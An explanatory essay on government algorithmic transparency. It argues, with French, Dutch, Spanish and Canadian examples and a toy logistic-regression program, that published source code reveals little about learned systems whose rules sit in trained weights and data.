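# Why publishing source code reveals little about learned systems in public administration

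## The parts of a government decision system and what citizens ask about it

Public authorities use computer programs to calculate taxes, award benefits and choose whose file an inspector should check. Several governments publish the source code of such programs, or have promised to. Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write for a computer to carry out. If people wrote the decision rules, the code contains them, and a patient reader can work out what the program will do with a given person. Many newer programs get their decision rule from data about past cases. Their source code mostly describes how to find and apply a rule, while the rule itself is usually in a separate file of numbers. Citizens therefore learn much less from the published code of such a system than they might expect. How much they learn depends on the kind of system and on what else the authority publishes.

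### A tax calculation

French income tax is an example of the older, rule-based kind of system. For income earned in 2025, the French tax authority, DGFiP (2026), charges nothing on the first 11,600 euros, 11 percent on income between that and 29,579 euros, and 30, 41 and 45 percent in the brackets above. A single person who declares a salary of 19,300 euros has a taxable income of 17,370 euros after a flat 10 percent deduction. The tax on the 5,770 euros above the first threshold is 11 percent, or about 635 euros. A reduction for small tax bills lowers this to 25 euros, and because the state does not collect amounts under 61 euros, the person pays nothing.

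The program that calculates taxes for all of France is long, but its individual steps are simple. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, counted 92,000 lines of rules in the 2018 version. In their simplified example of a rule, households with three or more children get a tax break of 20 percent of the tax owed or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger, and everyone else gets the minimum. Ramotti, in *A Transparent Decision-Making in the Digital Age*, likens this "if/then" pattern to legal reasoning, in which certain conditions lead to a set consequence.

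Merigoux and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to reproduce the calculation, so that taxpayers could understand a bill that differs from their own estimate and citizens could check the program against the law. Published rules allow this if the publication is complete, but in 2020 the authority had held back 35,000 lines of connecting code and some of the data the calculation needs. The researchers spent over a year reconstructing how the system behaved. Publishing more material of the same kind could have closed most of that gap.

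### A benefits check, from application to appeal

Claire is an imagined claimant in France. She has a low-paid job and lives with her 20-year-old son, who has just started work. Her path follows the one in *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), in which Cnaf, France's national family benefits fund, describes the scoring model it began using in January 2026.

Claire applies for a wage supplement and declares her household, her income and her rent. Her answers and the information the benefits office already holds about her are the input data. Preparation code turns these raw records into the few facts that the model accepts, such as her average supplement over the past twelve months or whether a child over 19 lives in the home. People choose these facts, partly on statistical grounds. Cnaf tried age limits of 18, 19 and 20 and kept 19 because it correlated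 most strongly with overpayments.

Once a month, a computer runs the trained model on the file of every household that receives benefits and gives each one a risk score. The office sorts the files by score and checks those above a threshold. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues analyzed Rotterdam's welfare scoring model in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. That city referred the top 10 percent for investigation. The French procedure has no fixed threshold. Inspectors work from the sorted list, so the more checks an office carries out, the further down the list it goes. Claire's chance of a visit therefore depends partly on staffing, which appears in neither the code nor the model.

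An official decides whether a score leads to a visit. French inspectors may depart from the list because they have other information about a file or are planning an efficient route for a day of home visits. How much this human step matters is open to dispute. Ethics committee minutes published by Cnaf (2025) include a warning that the law may treat the process as an automated decision if the score in fact determines the outcome, even though a person takes part.

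Suppose an inspector picks Claire. In 2024, about a third of the 166,000 French checks that started from a score took place on site, and the rest on paper. Visits can be intrusive. In Rotterdam, investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes, according to Braun and colleagues. Claire's inspector finds that she did not declare her son's wages. The office recalculates her benefits and demands money back, which is the decision she can appeal. Her appeal will mostly concern the benefit rules and the facts, which she can look up and dispute. The score determined only that her file was checked rather than her neighbour's, and the repayment demand need not mention it.

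### Code, weights, training data and target

The system that scores Claire's case is a learned system because its decision rule comes from past examples. The source code of such a system consists of two programs. The training code produces a model from past cases, and the running code uses that model to score a new case. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) similarly separate a system's building phase from its use phase.

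The model itself sits between the two programs. It consists of weights, which are numbers produced by training that determine how inputs become outputs. The authority stores them in a model file. Ramotti also distinguishes source code, which people can read, from the model, which is made up of numerical parameters. According to *Open source practices in artificial intelligence*, an analysis by the French data protection authority CNIL, people who call an AI model open generally mean that its developer has published the weights, with or without the code.

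Training data are the past cases with their recorded outcomes. Cnaf used 12,000 randomly drawn files that inspectors had checked. Rotterdam used people it had already investigated, who may not resemble welfare recipients in general. The target is the outcome the model learns to predict, and someone has to choose that too. Rotterdam's target was fraud, while Cnaf's is an overpayment that totals at least 600 euros and has lasted at least six months, whether or not the claimant meant to deceive. Cnaf's target excludes underpayments, although they make up a quarter of the sums corrected by checks of all kinds. Cnaf justifies this by saying that 60 percent of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 percent of underpayments.

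Fitting a model means finding the weights that best reproduce the recorded outcomes. If x is the inputs for one household and w is the weights, the score is f(x; w), where f is the general form of the calculation. The semicolon separates the inputs, which differ between households, from the weights, which are the same for all of them. Programmers choose f, but the fitting determines w.

Each past case supplies a pair: the inputs xᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the inspector found an overpayment that met the target and 0 if not. In the French sample 18 percent of the files were ones. A common method of training starts with arbitrary weights, computes a score for every past case and compares it with what really happened. Bad predictions incur a penalty. With the usual penalty for yes-or-no outcomes, a household that did have an overpayment adds about 0.1 to the total if the model gave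 it a probability of 90 percent, and about 2.3 if the model gave it 10 percent. The training code then shifts the weights a little in whichever direction lowers the total, and repeats this until the total stops falling. In symbols, the final weights are

ŵ = the w that minimises Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; w)),

where L is the penalty for one case and the sum runs over all the training data.

A reader of the training code can see f, L and the search procedure. The weights ŵ also depend on the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), which come from the authority's records, so the same code run on other records can yield a model that treats the same person in the opposite way. After training, Cnaf keeps its model fixed for several years and applies the same weights to millions of households.

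### Two kinds of model

The French score uses logistic regression, a method much older than the current interest in AI. It multiplies each input by its own weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

f(x; w) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ)).

In a small statistical model like this one, the weights are called coefficients. They are easiest to read as odds ratios. A probability of 10 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, and an odds ratio is the factor by which a characteristic multiplies those odds when all other inputs stay the same. For a coefficient w₁, it equals e^w₁. In the version of the model for the period before the state began filling in claimants' income declarations, Cnaf gives an odds ratio of 2.7 for an average wage supplement above 250 euros a month, compared with no supplement, and 1.5 for a child over 19 in the home. The odds ratio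 for a file managed by a professional guardian is 0.3, since someone competent fills in the forms.

Suppose that a household otherwise like Claire's, with no supplement and no adult child, would score 10 percent, a figure invented for this example. Its odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the two real ratios, 2.7 and 1.5, gives Claire odds of 4.05 to 9, or a probability of about 31 percent. Anyone who has the coefficients, including the starting value w₀, can do this calculation on paper. Ramotti describes the numerical part of a learned system as not directly comprehensible to humans, which goes too far for a model with 17 inputs. The legal definition of an "AI system" is also a poor guide to whether the code contains the decision rule. The European Commission places some systems based on linear or logistic regression outside that definition, but their coefficients still come from data,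 so the code contains the rule only if someone writes the coefficients into it.

Rotterdam used boosted decision trees, which are harder to read. A decision tree is a short series of questions about a person, such as whether the person is a woman. Each answer leads to another question or to a "leaf" that holds a number. Training builds the trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. To score a person, the model adds up their numbers from all the trees and scales the sum to between 0 and 1. Braun and colleagues found that the Rotterdam model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each, drawing on 315 inputs. That makes as many as 4,500 questions and 5,000 leaf values, all set in training. There is no odds ratio to look up, because the effect of one answer depends on the others. A reader can follow one case through one tree, but has to run the model to learn how it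 treats a group such as young mothers.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also have the form f(x; w), with billions of weights and in some cases more than a trillion. They learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text. A person who reads their weights one by one learns almost nothing from them.

### What citizens ask

A public administration has power over people who cannot take their business elsewhere. Private firms can often keep their reasons to themselves, but administrative law in many countries requires an administration to give reasons for its decisions, treat like cases alike and let people contest the outcome. Ramotti argues that people can defend themselves against an algorithmic decision only if they understand its rationale. He borrows a distinction from the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr between "fishbowl" transparency, which lets outsiders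 see what an administration does, and "reasoned" transparency, which tells them why. Publishing source code provides the first kind, and for a tax program it also supplies much of the reasoning.

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, treat disclosure as a necessary first step to accountability, after which courts, parliaments and others still have to question what they receive. Their example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a learning algorithm. Officials reportedly justified decisions to the victims by saying "because the algorithm said so". They also distrust explanations that an authority writes itself, since outsiders can't check them unless the underlying material is open too. That is a fair reason to publish code, weights and data even if few citizens will ever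 read them.

Most people do not begin by asking about the code. In a British study, CDEI's *Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2021), participants initially knew little about public-sector algorithms. After seeing examples, they wanted a description of the algorithm, the reason for using it, and information about the data, the risks, the role of humans and whom to contact, among other things. For a person in Claire's position, or a journalist or court looking into cases like hers, most of this can be reduced to four questions.

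Citizens first need to know whether the system scored them, because otherwise they have no reason to ask anything else. Government-backed auditors in Rotterdam found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to an investigation by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site. The answer is in the authority's own records of whom it scored and when.

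A full answer to the question "Why was I selected?" requires the person's inputs, the model's weights, the threshold used that day and anything the official added. Claire might learn from such an answer that her wage supplement counted most, and she might also find that the office had the wrong figure for it.

Citizens may ask whether the system treats groups lawfully. The list of inputs helps answer this but rarely settles it. Cnaf left out nationality, sex and address, but other inputs can still act as proxies for characteristics that a model does not use directly, as knowledge of Dutch can for ethnic origin. A sensitive input does not prove a breach either. Cnaf's *Modèle DMDE 2018*, which lists the odds ratios for the fund's previous model, gives single-parent families a ratio of 1.7, compared with 1 for couples with children. French discrimination law covers family situation but allows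 its use where the aim is legitimate and the means are necessary and appropriate. To judge whether a system meets that test, people need to know how often it selects each group and what the checks then find.

Citizens also ask whether the system works. The natural comparison is selecting people at random. In France, 18 percent of randomly drawn files contained an overpayment that met the target, so a score is useful only if inspectors who follow it find clearly more than that. The remaining checks fall on false positives, people who turn out to have done nothing wrong. Cnaf plans to compare its model with a random draw and with the cruder rule of checking whoever receives the most money, which would need no learned weights.

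## Why the same program can reach opposite decisions

A learned system's decision about a person depends on its code, its weights and the facts it receives about that person. The weights come from past cases and are not in the code unless someone copies them there, as happened with the French family benefits score. Someone who has only the code therefore cannot tell whom the system will select.

Few people who build such systems would dispute any of this, but it leaves open how much the missing weights matter. A very small program is enough to show that the weights can reverse the decision rule, not just fine-tune one whose outline is already plain from the code.

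### One program in three towns

Suppose three towns use the same program to choose which benefit files to check. It considers one fact about each household, whether it moved house last year, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. In simplified form, this is the whole program:

```
past = load("checked_files")
w0, w1 = fit_logistic(past.moved, past.error)
for h in load("current_households"):
    score = 1 / (1 + exp(-(w0 + w1 * h.moved)))
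    if score > 0.25: flag(h)
```

The second line trains a logistic regression on files that inspectors have already checked. The last three lines score every current household and flag those above 0.25.

Town A has checked 100 randomly chosen households that moved and 100 that did not. Inspectors found errors in 40 of the movers' files and in 10 of the others. Training finds the scores with the smallest total penalty, which here are the observed error rates, 0.40 and 0.10. For the 100 movers, a score of 0.40 gives a total penalty of about 67.3, compared with 72.7 for a score of 0.25 and 69.3 for a score of 0.50. The program can match both rates exactly because it has two weights and only two kinds of household to fit.

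The weights follow from the odds. A household that did not move has x = 0, so its score depends only on w₀, which is the logarithm of 10/90, or −2.20. For movers, w₀ + w₁ must equal the logarithm of 40/60, or −0.41, so w₁ is +1.79. This corresponds to an odds ratio of 6, because odds of 40 to 60 are six times odds of 10 to 90. Town A's program flags every household that moved and no others.

In town B, inspectors found the reverse, with errors in 10 of 100 movers' files and 40 of 100 non-movers' files. Perhaps the office there phones everyone who reports a new address and reviews the file with them, so errors accumulate among people who don't move. The coefficient is −1.79 and the odds ratio is 1/6, so town B's program flags all non-movers and no movers. A family that moved last year is checked in one town but not the other, although both run the same five lines of code.

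A complete reversal is an extreme case, but much smaller differences in the records can also change decisions. If town A had found errors in 26 of its 100 movers' files, the program would still flag every mover, but if it had found errors in only 24, the program would flag nobody.

In town C, movers and non-movers make mistakes equally often, in 10 percent of files. The office picked 100 non-movers at random to check, but it checked movers only after a tip-off. People who are reported are more likely to have mistakes in their files, and 40 of the 100 movers it checked did. Town C's records therefore look exactly like town A's, and training produces the same weights.

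| Town | Errors found, movers | Errors found, non-movers | True error rates, movers and non-movers | w₁ | Odds ratio | Program flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40% and 10% | +1.79 | 6 | movers |
| B | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 10% and 40% | −1.79 | 1/6 | non-movers |
| C | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 10% and 10% | +1.79 | 6 | movers |

Of every 100 households that the program flags in town C, about 90 are false positives, compared with 60 in town A, even though no line of the code is wrong. Publishing the weights would immediately reveal the difference between A and B, but it would not help with C, whose weights are the same as A's. The usual test, which compares a model's scores with records set aside from training, would not help either, because the movers in those records also came from tip-offs. To find the mistake, someone has to learn how the office picked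 its files or count the results of the checks afterwards.

Real systems run into versions of this problem. Rotterdam trained its model on people it had already chosen to investigate. Some tools that predict reoffending learn from re-arrest records, including COMPAS, which US courts have used to score defendants. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, object that police often arrest some groups at higher rates than others, so a model trained on arrests can reinforce the bias. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks around spots that doctors already thought cancerous. Like the tip-offs, the ink recorded somebody's earlier suspicion, and it would be missing when the model judged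 a new patient.

### Different models from the same code and data

In the three towns, the trouble comes from the records or from the way the office gathered them. Training can also cause trouble. D'Amour and colleagues found that two models trained in the same way on the same records often make different mistakes. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on data held back from training. They retrained systems for recognizing images, reading medical scans, processing language and predicting illness from health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The resulting models did about equally well on ordinary tests, but their results varied on tests of particular groups or changed conditions.

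The five-line program uses logistic regression, which has a single best pair of weights for these records, and any sound fitting routine will find that pair. Neural networks start from random weights, and training can produce many different sets of final weights.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how often such models disagree about individual cases. They trained 1,500 models to classify medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In their main experiments, statistical tests distinguished only two models from the best in their group. Yet the share of images on which a group was not unanimous ranged from 1.2 percent for one set of blood-cell models to 50 percent for one set of breast-ultrasound models. Some of that disagreement may come from models that are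 less accurate, since measured accuracy within one ultrasound group varied by up to 16 percent without the tests detecting a difference.

Chance affected the answers less when the models were more accurate. Moving to a larger network raised average accuracy on breast ultrasound from 84.7 to 89.1 percent, and the share of images with a unanimous answer grew by 12.8 percentage points. Chance probably matters more in public administration, where outcomes are usually much harder to predict than the type of a blood cell.

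Opposite decisions can also arise without random starting weights. Even if a procedure always returns the same model, other models may fit the data equally well. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, construct an example with 100 cases and two yes-or-no inputs. In a benefits office, the inputs might be whether a person moved house and whether they changed jobs, with 25 people for each combination of answers. In this example, only people who did exactly one of the two things have an error in their file. A rule that adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold can't get all four groups right. Four different rules each misjudge a different group and get the other three right, so all four are 75 percent accurate. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and everyone's result depends on which rule the developer chooses.

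Marx and colleagues measure this in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a developer swapped the chosen model for a single competitor. In the example, ambiguity is 100 percent and discrepancy is 50 percent. In data on US defendants whom COMPAS had scored, one model was only 1 percent less accurate than the best model but reversed its predictions for over 17 percent of people. The choice among such models affected predictions for 44 percent of people.

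Accuracy puts a limit on how far models can diverge. If two models make opposite yes-or-no predictions about a person, one of them must be wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. In symbols,

δ ≤ 2R + ε,

where δ is the discrepancy, R is the error rate of the best model and ε is the extra error that one is prepared to accept in a competitor. The four rules in the example reach this limit, with R at 25 percent and ε at zero. A model that is wrong about 5 percent of people leaves little room for disagreement, whereas one that is wrong about 30 percent leaves a great deal.

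In practice, how often similarly accurate models disagree varies. The figures most relevant to public administration come from Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool, RisCanvi, since 2009. Its scores inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo trained alternatives to it and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. They kept 78 models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. On average, two of these models gave the same prediction for 91 percent of people. All 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent of the people. The prediction for the remaining former prisoners, more than 500 people, depended on which model was used. Most of them had scores close to the threshold.

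This is much better than the worst case the models' error rates allowed, and it suggests that multiplicity is sometimes a modest problem. Still, 30 percent is probably an underestimate. The Catalan study compared only the models the researchers had found, while the COMPAS figure covers every model of its type within the accuracy limit. The 78 models also had to satisfy extra conditions, which Singh and Castillo think may have made them more similar.

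This can also affect some groups more than others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that ambiguity in predictions of re-arrest was 39 percent for African Americans, 49 percent for white people and 98 percent for Hispanic people.

The coefficients of the 78 Catalan models differed widely, even though their predictions mostly agreed. Two models could rate the same man as high risk for different reasons. An explanation based on one model's weights is true of that model, but the explanation would be different for another model that is just as good.

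Further publication could close part of this gap. Given the code, the training data, the random seed and the software versions, outsiders could in principle rebuild the same model, but they would still not learn why the authority chose it over others that perform equally well. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) argues that this freedom makes the choice harder to justify, but also lets a developer look for a model that treats people better without giving up accuracy. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the person at risk of punishment. In their test, this wrongly labelled 28 percent of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43 percent for the single models they started from. It also missed 31 percent of those who did reoffend, up from 17 percent. Choosing between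 these error rates is a political decision, and an authority can make it without changing the code that scores people.

### The limits of reading any program

Kroll, Huey and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, already noted in passing in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that the code of a learned system exposes the learning method but not the rule it produces. Their broader claim is that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a process is fair, and most of their evidence concerns ordinary programs in which people wrote every rule.

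Even experts overlook things when they read code. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years although anyone could inspect the code. Commercial tools built to find such errors also missed it. Some programmers compete to write code that deliberately does something wrong, such as miscounting votes, but looks correct to a careful reader.

A program's results also depend on things outside its source code. The five-line program calls a ready-made routine, `fit_logistic`, and some such routines pull the weights toward zero unless the programmer turns this off. The same line can therefore produce different weights in two offices if their routines differ. Kroll and colleagues add that many programs use the time of day as the starting point for their random choices. Nobody can reproduce the result later unless the program recorded the time.

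Running a program on test cases reveals more, but only about the cases tested. Two tests cover every case for the town program, which has two possible inputs, but a program with forty yes-or-no inputs would need more than a trillion. In theory, too, no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of interest. Programmers can still write a particular program so that others can prove things about it, so this limit matters less than it may seem.

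The most practical difficulty is that a citizen cannot tell whether the published program handled their case. An official may have picked them on a whim and attributed the choice to the computer. Activity logs cannot prove which happened, since anyone with sufficient access can rewrite them.

Kroll and colleagues propose a remedy for this last problem that does not require publishing the code, which is what they mean by "not necessary". Before handling any cases, the authority publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the decision rule without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. The authority can later prove mathematically that a given decision followed from that rule. People then know that the same rule applied to everyone and that nobody wrote it with them in mind, while tax cheats do not learn what inspectors look for.

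The proposal is a good answer to the fear of favouritism, and for a learned system the envelope could contain the weights. It does not show that the rule is sensible, a limit acknowledged in the proposal. Town C could prove that it had applied its mistaken rule to every mover alike. The public also cannot debate a rule that stays in the envelope.

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* separates three reasons why outsiders may fail to understand an algorithm. A company or a state may keep it secret, readers may lack the technical skill, or the difficulty may arise from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates. Ramotti makes much the same division, into legal, linguistic and structural opacity. Publishing source code ends the secrecy around the code. Readers may still lack the skill to understand it, but journalists and researchers can read it for them.

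The town program shows that the third reason does not explain the whole problem with learned systems. The program's two weights are easy to read, but the towns have not published them. Town C's error fits none of the three categories, because a reader could understand the code and the weights completely and still know nothing about the tip-offs. The argument therefore does not depend on machine learning being beyond human understanding, a claim Kroll (2018) rejects in *The fallacy of inscrutability*.

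### What the code settles without the weights

Defenders of publication reasonably reply that source code can show which facts a system uses, what it tries to predict, where the threshold lies and whom it leaves out. People made these choices, and officials should have to answer for them. On this view, the weights are a technical detail.

A reader of the code can establish anything that holds for every possible set of weights. For example, if the program never loads a household's nationality, no set of weights can make it use nationality directly. Kroll and colleagues call such facts invariants, and they accept that reading code is useful for finding out what data a program takes in and where its behaviour changes at a threshold.

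Programmers can also write more of the rule into the code. Singh and Castillo allowed only coefficients of zero or more, and arranged every input so that a higher value was a worse sign. Anyone reading their training code can be sure, without seeing any weights, that progress in rehabilitation never raises a prisoner's score. The same restriction in the town program would have prevented the reversal in town B. The best permitted coefficient there is zero, which gives every household a score of 0.25, and the program flags nobody. An authority that wants its published code to be informative could adopt such restrictions, though they would make its system somewhat less accurate.

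Without them, a reader learns less from the four items than their names suggest. The town program's target is a column labelled `error`. The code would run the same way whether inspectors had entered only fraud there, only honest mistakes, or only cases where the office had paid too little. The label's meaning depends on the instructions the inspectors followed. The threshold of 0.25 is visible, but the number of households above it depends on the weights. The French score has no fixed threshold.

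How much the published code helps citizens depends on what they want to know. People can tell from the code whether the system scored them only if the code excludes them. If it skips pensioners, for example, every pensioner can conclude that this program did not score them, provided that the office runs the published version. Everyone else can learn only that the system may have scored them.

The list of inputs narrows down the possible reasons why the system selected a person. In the town program, a mover who knows that the program flagged them can infer that movers score above 0.25, because the score depends on nothing else. Such an inference is no longer possible when there are several inputs. With the 17 in the French model, a household would know which facts might have counted, but without the coefficients it could not tell which of them raised its score and which lowered it.

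The code is most useful for judging whether the system treats groups lawfully. If the code uses a characteristic that the law forbids the authority to use, a court may need little other evidence. The absence of such an input is weaker evidence that the system is lawful, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. Suppose that most recent movers in all three towns are immigrants. The program then singles out immigrants for checks in A and C and largely spares them in B, although its five lines are the same in every town and don't mention immigrants.

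The code can show what the system's designers would count as success, and perhaps how they tested for it, but not whether the system works. In town A, 40 of every 100 files that the program flags contain an error, while in town C only 10 do, which is no better than drawing households at random.

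## Laws that treat source code as a public record

The laws that open government code to the public mostly do not distinguish between rules that programmers write and rules that a model learns from data. They grew out of freedom of information and efforts to save money on software, and they treat a tax calculator and a fraud model as the same kind of record. Hardly any mention a model's weights. A citizen's access therefore depends on how officials and judges interpret general words such as "document", and on exemptions that lawmakers often wrote with other records in mind.

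### France

The Digital Republic Act of October 2016 added source code to the examples of administrative documents in France's code on relations between the public and the administration, alongside reports, statistics and correspondence. Authorities must publish such documents online or give them to people who ask, unless one of two articles on protected secrets prevents it. The French Ministry of Defence quotes this duty in its access rules.

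If an authority refuses to release a document or stays silent for a month, the requester can turn to CADA, the independent commission on access to administrative documents. CADA's opinion does not bind the authority, but the requester must go to CADA before suing. Even after winning in court, the requester may not get the document. One member of the Assemblée nationale asked the government for a way to make authorities obey court rulings and hand over documents. Authorities have complaints too, and CADA's *Rapport d'activité 2025* has a chapter on the tension between transparency and their workload.

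The income tax program was an early success for disclosure. CADA advised in January 2015 that the program's source code was an administrative document, and the tax authority released it in 2016, some months before the Act. The released code contains the rules that the program uses to calculate tax, but the authority held some parts back.

University admission is a less clear-cut case. In 2016 the education ministry gave an association of secondary school pupils the code of its admission program, on paper. Parcoursup replaced that program in 2018, and the ministry put the new code online. Each university course ranks its applicants, and Parcoursup makes offers in ranked order, with adjustments such as a minimum share of scholarship holders. People wrote the rules for making these offers, and the code contains all of them.

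An applicant who wants to know why a course ranked her 412th will not find the answer in the published code. The university produces the ranking, sometimes with a spreadsheet that gives each school grade a weight, and the legislature protected these local formulas as part of a jury's confidential deliberations. After a students' union challenged the secrecy, the Constitutional Council's decision of 3 April 2020 gave the right of access to administrative documents constitutional value, as a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale notes. The Council let the formulas stay secret while admissions were under way, but required universities to publish afterwards the criteria they had used and how far they had relied on algorithms. Although no model had been trained on past cases, the published code still lacked the numbers that determined how applicants were ranked.

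The 2016 Act also requires authorities with at least 50 staff to publish, without waiting for a request, the rules that define their main algorithmic processing, if decisions about individuals rest on it. People affected by such a decision can separately ask for an explanation of their own case. For a learned system, "rules" may be a better word than "source code", because the rule that sorts people is in the weights. But an authority could also read "rules" as calling for a page of plain description. It might even argue that the duty does not cover a risk score, since the score leads only to a check and an official makes the decision that follows.

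Whether a citizen could demand the weights depends on how the statute is interpreted. Weights are hardly "source code" in the ordinary sense, but the statute's list of documents is open-ended and covers documents in any form, so a model file that an authority created for its public duties should qualify as a document. Training data are a harder case because they describe the households and incomes of real people. CADA's *guide pratique* names the right of access and data protection as the two sets of rules that govern open data in France. An authority might release totals or an anonymized extract, but neither would be enough to rebuild the model.

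### The 2018 decision on systems that revise their own rules

In 2018 the French parliament passed a law allowing administrations to make decisions about individuals entirely by computer in more circumstances. The Constitutional Council reviewed the law before it took effect and accepted the change on conditions in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. The authority must have enough command of the processing, and of how it evolves, to explain in detail to the person concerned how it worked in their case. The Council concluded from this that an administration may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

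The Council's ruling is much narrower than a ban on machine learning in French public administration, though people sometimes read it as one. Suppose town A retrained its program every night on the latest inspection results. A few corrections to the records could then make it flag every mover one day and none the next, with no change to the code. If a flag automatically stopped a household's benefit, this would be the kind of system the Council ruled out. If an official checked and approved each new set of weights, the Council's objection would no longer apply, even though the rule still came from data.

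The prohibition clearly does not cover the French family benefits score, because a model with frozen weights does not revise its own rules. An official also decides what to do about each file, though this matters less if inspectors follow the score almost automatically.

Under another condition in the same decision, an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm if it cannot disclose the principles by which the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. An authority that wants to keep its method hidden must therefore keep a person in the process. This adds no requirement for a risk score that only selects files for checking, because a person is already involved.

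### BOSCO, the best case for releasing code

Spain's most important ruling on government code concerns BOSCO, a program whose rules were all written by people. Electricity suppliers use it to check whether an applicant qualifies for a discount on electricity bills as a "vulnerable consumer", a status whose conditions are set out in a royal decree. Faulty configuration was blamed for excluding thousands of people in need from the discount.

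Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, test results and source code. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council granted the first two and refused the code. A specification describes what the programmers were supposed to build, and test results cover only the cases somebody thought to test. If a programmer misread the decree, the mistake will be in the code but may not appear in the specification or the test results.

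Two courts sided with the government. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) sets out their reasons before overturning their decisions. They held that the state can own intellectual property in its programs just as a company can. They also relied on a report by the ministry's head of information technology, who warned that an attacker could study the code for an unknown flaw and might use it to reach records of applicants' incomes, disabilities or status as victims of gender-based violence, and perhaps the connected tax and social security databases. The government's lawyer added that the program was only a tool, and that anyone refused the discount could challenge the refusal itself in court, where it would be judged against the law regardless of what the software had done.

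The lawyer's point is serious and applies well beyond Spain. An appeal corrects an individual mistake, but people who trust the computer's answer don't appeal, and a court that hears one case has no particular reason to suspect that the same line of code has turned down everybody in the same position. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), written while the case was pending, calls intellectual property an "excuse" for refusing to disclose how programs decide on people's rights. The argument does at least sound odd for BOSCO, a program that has no obvious market and exists to apply a public decree.

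On 11 September 2025, almost seven years after Civio's first complaint, the Supreme Court weighed these interests and ordered access to the code. According to a published summary of the ruling, the court treats access to public information as a constitutional right that individuals can enforce against the authorities, not just a principle of good administration. In *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, Wisner Glusko regards the judgment as a turning point. The judgment requires the state to give the code to Civio but does not create a general duty to publish the code of every public program. In *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio expects it to serve as a precedent for other systems.

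During the hearing, Civio narrowed its fallback request to the part of the code that takes the decision, so that it could check whether the code included the conditions in the law. This makes sense for BOSCO, but in the town program, which is a learned system, the corresponding line is `if score > 0.25: flag(h)`, and the law contains nothing to compare it with. In a report on access requests, Madrid's city government (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2025) describes source code as the set of technical instructions that determine how algorithms carry out a task. An official who applied that description literally could release the town program and withhold the weights. A requester who wants the weights would do better to ask for them explicitly and rely on the general right to public information, which the Supreme Court's reasoning strengthens.

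### Canada's duty to release code, and its removal

Canada came closest to a standing duty to publish the code of decision systems with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019 and binds most federal departments. Clause 6.2.6 required departments to release "custom source code owned by the Government of Canada", which excluded software licensed from vendors. Departments could also withhold code that processed data classified as Secret, Top Secret or Protected C, the highest grade for sensitive information outside national security, and anything that would be exempt under the Access to Information Act. The next clause let departments decide on "appropriate access restrictions" to released code, so it was not necessarily open to everyone.

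The directive defined source code as a program in its original, human-readable programming language, including algorithms, computer instructions and perhaps the developer's comments. Weights are neither instructions nor human-readable in that sense, and the definition does not mention data. A department could have published the code that trained a model and withheld the trained model without breaking the clause.

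The directive also did not cover many of the programs whose code would have been most informative to citizens. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes systems that only automate calculations or follow rules set out in legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. A Canadian equivalent of BOSCO would probably have been exempt. The Canada Revenue Agency is also exempt under its own statute, so the directive would not cover any federal counterpart to the French tax program. That left learned systems, whose code reveals little, and programs whose criteria officials had drawn up from their own experience and judgment. The clause was valuable for the second group because their criteria might not be written down anywhere else the public could see.

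In the fall of 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed deleting the duty. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) explains that departments no longer had to release any other government source code, because the government had already rescinded its earlier rules on the subject. This reasoning treats the code of a decision system like any other government software and does not address why such code was singled out, which is that these programs affect people's rights. The proposal also removed the definition of source code, since the term would no longer appear. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which prints the old and new wording side by side, shows no replacement for the clause.

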